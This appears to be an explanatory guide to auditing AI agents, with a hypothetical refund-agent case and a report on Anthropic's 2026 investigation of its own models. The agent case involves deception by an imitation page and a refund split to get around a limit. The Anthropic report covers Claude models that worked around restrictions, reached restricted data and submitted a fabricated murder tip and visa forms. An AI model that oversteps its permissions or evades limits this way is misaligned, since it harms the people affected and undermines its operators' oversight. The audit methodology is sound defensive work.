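| Sources | "We use trusted data." | The agents use the shop's order database and the carrier's tracking service at a fixed address. Above a certain amount, the claims desk must also confirm the loss. We withhold the amount to prevent fraud. |
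| Tests | "We tested the system thoroughly." | In 300 simulated complaints with an imitation tracking page, the agents paid no refunds. In 300 with a parcel that was really lost, they wrongly refused 12. |
| Failures and incidents | "There are no significant issues." | In one run, the agents split a €480 refund into three payments to one customer. We searched all 4,200 earlier runs for repeated refunds on one order and found two more. |
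| Records | "We keep detailed logs." | We keep every payment, refusal and approval, with the related messages and tracking results, for 12 months. An outside service timestamps the record's latest hash every day. |
| Identity and contact | "Contact us with any questions." | Each email states that an AI agent sent it for the shop. A manager answers appeals within five working days. |
| Changes | "We are always improving." | Since version 1, we have replaced the limit per payment with a limit per order and fixed the carrier's address. We repeated all tests after both changes. |

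The test results leave some uncertainty. If there are no failures in *n* attempts, the true failure rate could be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, so after 300 clean runs it could still be as high as about 1%. The 12 wrongful refusals give an observed rate of 4%, and the true rate is probably between about 2% and 7%. If the shop handled 1,000 genuine losses a year, roughly 20 to 70 customers would need the appeal route. Both figures apply only to the version tested, so the shop would have to repeat the tests before publishing the same numbers for a new model.

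## Carrying out the audit

The shop itself produced the test results and incident counts in its report, and an audit lets someone else check them. Some audits investigate one disputed run, while others examine a sample of ordinary runs to estimate how often an agent breaks its rules.

### Nine steps for a disputed run

Nian and colleagues treat the integrity of the evidence as the foundation for their other four conditions, so an auditor should secure the evidence before interpreting it. A reasonable order of work is:

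1. Fix the question and the rules. The auditor writes down which action is in dispute and the exact wording of each rule in force that day. Auditors go wrong here if they choose the rules after reading the record. A report that covers only the rules the agent broke is a sign of this.
2. Secure the evidence. The auditor copies the record, the ledger and the saved sources, notes their hashes, and asks outside companies to preserve their own records. The usual mistake is to accept a selection of "relevant" entries from the operator, which often leaves gaps in the sequence numbers.
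3. Confirm the model, instructions and permissions at the time of the run. It is easy to examine the current version by accident. A configuration file dated after the run gives this away.
4. Compare the record with the ledger in both directions. In tests, a mechanical comparison caught most alterations, including many of a kind that readers missed. An auditor who only looks up each recorded action in the ledger will miss omissions. One sign is that the payment company's total is higher than the total in the record.
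5. Rebuild the sequence, including refusals, retries and approvals. Auditors tend to work back from the harmful action and stop at the first plausible reason, which leaves earlier steps unexplained. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) points out that one action may contain several decisions with different origins. In a refund, the decision to pay might come from a tracking page and the amount from a limit, so the auditor should trace each separately.
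6. Return "comply", "violate" or "undecidable" for each rule. The common error is to treat missing evidence as compliance. A "comply" verdict that cites no entry in the record deserves suspicion.
7. Assign responsibility. Blame often falls on whichever component acted last. *AUDITA* (2026), a proposed auditing system for groups of agents, separates involvement in an outcome from culpability, which requires that a party's own conduct breached a registered duty. A finding that names a party but no duty has probably confused the two.
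8. Test the proposed cause with counterfactual reruns. If a report quotes the agent's reasoning but gives no rates with and without the supposed cause, the auditor has probably just accepted the agent's explanation.
9. Report the findings and follow them up. Many auditors close a case when the operator promises a fix, and the sign is that nobody has repeated the test that failed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that findings state their assumptions and lapse automatically when a key assumption stops being true.

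### A verdict on the refunds

Suppose an auditor has the shop's record, the payment company's records, the model provider's copies and a separate approval log. The auditor checks three of the shop's rules:

- Refunds above €200 per order need approval: violate. The agents paid €480 on one order, and the approval log contains no approval.
- Emails must disclose that an AI agent sent them: comply. The customer's email contains the notice.
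- The agents may refund only parcels that are really missing: undecidable. The imitation page is not evidence either way, and the carrier has not yet supplied its delivery record.

The auditor also finds that the manager entered the limit as €200 per payment. Responsibility then divides as follows:

| Party | Finding | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Shop | Responsible for the breach of its limit. Its manager entered the wrong limit, and its payment system kept no total for the order. | Proof that the supplier had promised to enforce a limit per order |
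| Agent's supplier | No breach found. The harness enforced the limit that the manager entered. | Such a promise, or reruns in which the agents split refunds despite a clear rule |
| Payment service | No breach found. It carried out three correctly authorised instructions. | A contractual duty to stop repeated refunds |
| Impostor | Responsible for the deception that probably led to the refund. Identity unknown. | Evidence of who registered the look-alike domain |

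If the parcel did arrive, the shop has lost €480. With the correct limit, the agents could have paid at most €200 without a manager, so at least €280 of the loss required both the shop's mistake and the deception. A court might divide the loss differently. The customer benefited from the refunds, but nothing so far connects her to the imitation page, so the auditor should not treat her as the impostor.

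### Anthropic's investigation of its own models

Anthropic investigated its own agents and published the findings on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Claude models had run commands on outside servers, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and described the real-world impact as minimal.

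It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore cannot compare most of the cases with the organisations' own records. One exception is a false tip to the Philadelphia police, who published their own account.

An auditor needs a second account of an agent's actions, like the one the police gave after Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder. The model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which concerned the murder. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), it used the page's form at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July to report a sighting that it had made up. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. They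 then found it in their records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days after Claude sent it, and told the police nine days later, on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it told them as soon as it had completed its technical review. But according to the police, the company had ended the test and added a validation step the day it found the tip. An operator doesn't need to finish its analysis before warning the people affected, and a short notice on 28 September would have let the police check their records sooner.

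Detection took so long partly because Anthropic reviewed old transcripts of cybersecurity tests first and those it considered lower-risk last. Novaknown also cites reports that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, 19 of them in August, when the false tip was already in the company's logs. A quicker review might have led Anthropic to restrict form submissions before most of those applications, although they came from a different task.

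The instructions caused a separate problem. According to ABC News, they ruled out purchases, logins, new accounts, the use of personal data and anything "destructive", but not submitting forms. Whether a false murder tip is "destructive" depends on what the word means, so an auditor might have to return "undecidable" on that rule even with perfect logs.

Anthropic attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. It explains the tip more specifically, saying that Claude appears to have been producing example content. An auditor could test this on a private copy of the page. If Claude stopped submitting the form after reading that real investigators would receive it, the explanation would be more credible.

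Anthropic is also changing its training, and it has turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations. Its condition for restoring access is that monitoring must "reliably catch behaviors like these", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a program that blocks an action, ends the task and alerts a person when a model tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gains internet access. That program might not have stopped the tip, because the test deliberately used live web pages. A follow-up audit should therefore stage unwanted form submissions on copied pages and count how many the monitoring catches.

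### Sampling ordinary runs

An auditor who examines only complaints and known incidents will not learn how an agent usually behaves. A program can check every run against a rule such as a refund limit. For other rules, such as treating customers fairly, a person has to read the runs, so the auditor usually takes a random sample.

If a share *p* of all runs violate a rule, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs include no violation is

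(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the violation rate *p* is 1%, the chance that all *n* = 300 runs are clean is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, or just under 5%. As with the shop's simulated complaints, 300 clean runs therefore put the upper limit on the violation rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single violation among the 300 runs raises it from 1% to about 1.6%.

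Undecidable runs do not count as compliant. If 270 of the 300 runs comply and the other 30 lack the fields needed to check the rule, up to 10% of the sample may have violated it. The calculation also assumes that the reader notices every violation. A reader who catches only 80% of them learns as much from 300 runs as a perfect reader would from 240, and the upper limit on the violation rate rises to about 1.25%.

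Random samples often miss rare events. Among 4,201 runs, the shop found three that refunded the same order more than once, including the disputed run. A random sample of 300 would have missed all three about 80% of the time, while a simple search of the payment records finds them immediately. For an error that happens once in 100,000 runs, even a sample of 3,000 has only about a 3% chance of including it. A sample without errors is therefore weak evidence that no such error occurred, which matters if one could ruin a customer. Auditors should check every large payment and every other action that is hard to undo, and use random samples for the rest.

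A sample is also weak evidence if the operator chose it, even in good faith. Anthropic's first search for unauthorised access missed the fourth incident because it covered only transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. The auditor should draw the sample from a complete list of runs and check that list against someone else's records, such as the payment company's. The operator should deposit the hash of its log before it learns which runs the auditor has picked, so that it cannot alter their records unnoticed.

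Changes to the agent can make a sample much smaller than it looks. If the shop switched models after 200 of the 300 sampled runs, only 100 come from the current agent, and finding no violations in them puts an upper bound of about 3% on its violation rate.

### Who should carry out the audit

An operator's own staff know its systems best and can start an audit immediately, but they have reasons to prefer a mild conclusion. Brundage and colleagues propose rules for auditors of the companies that develop the most capable models. Auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the company, and people moving between the industry and auditing would have to observe a waiting period. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. The audited company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions.

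Payment is harder to solve. An auditor paid by the operator may worry about losing the next contract, and Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives without settling on one. In the shop's case, an insurer or the payment company could choose the auditor, and the shop could pay a fixed fee whatever the verdict. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation. Several members of the group work for organisations that assess AI companies, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits, but the conflicts of interest they describe are real.

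They define four levels of assurance, which depend largely on how much an auditor has to take on trust. Level 1 matches the best current practice. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, involves more access to confidential information and less reliance on the company's statements. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so no audit of a leading AI developer can currently rule out a determined effort to mislead the auditor.

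The same applies to smaller operators. An auditor who has only the shop's record can check whether the record is internally consistent. An auditor who also has the payment company's records can look for missing payments. The auditor needs the original configuration and a safe place to rerun it to test why the agents paid. The audit report should state which of these the auditor had.

Few people are competent in all of security, AI testing, accounting and law, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors form consortia or hire subcontractors. Separate investigations of the same events can also help. On 23 October, Anthropic published its assessment of Claude Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions in AISI's hacking exercise alongside an independent report. AISI also had a stake because it ran the test, and it no longer enables internet access by default. But readers can compare two accounts from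 organisations with different interests.

AI auditors are useful because people cannot read every run. In Anthropic's wider search, an initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again, which is encouraging, but only a small test.

AI auditors also make characteristic mistakes. In *AUDITA*'s tests, AI judges always named a culprit, even for accidents. The transcripts are also a risk because they may contain text from strangers. A hidden instruction on the imitation tracking page could reach the AI auditor as well as the service agent, so the auditor should have no tools that can change anything and no authority to close a case.

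Before relying on an AI auditor, the person in charge can test it by adding runs with known violations, and some with harmless accidents, to its workload and counting its errors. An auditor model from a different company than the agent's may be less likely to share the agent's blind spots. A person should check each violation the AI auditor reports and read a random sample of the runs it cleared.
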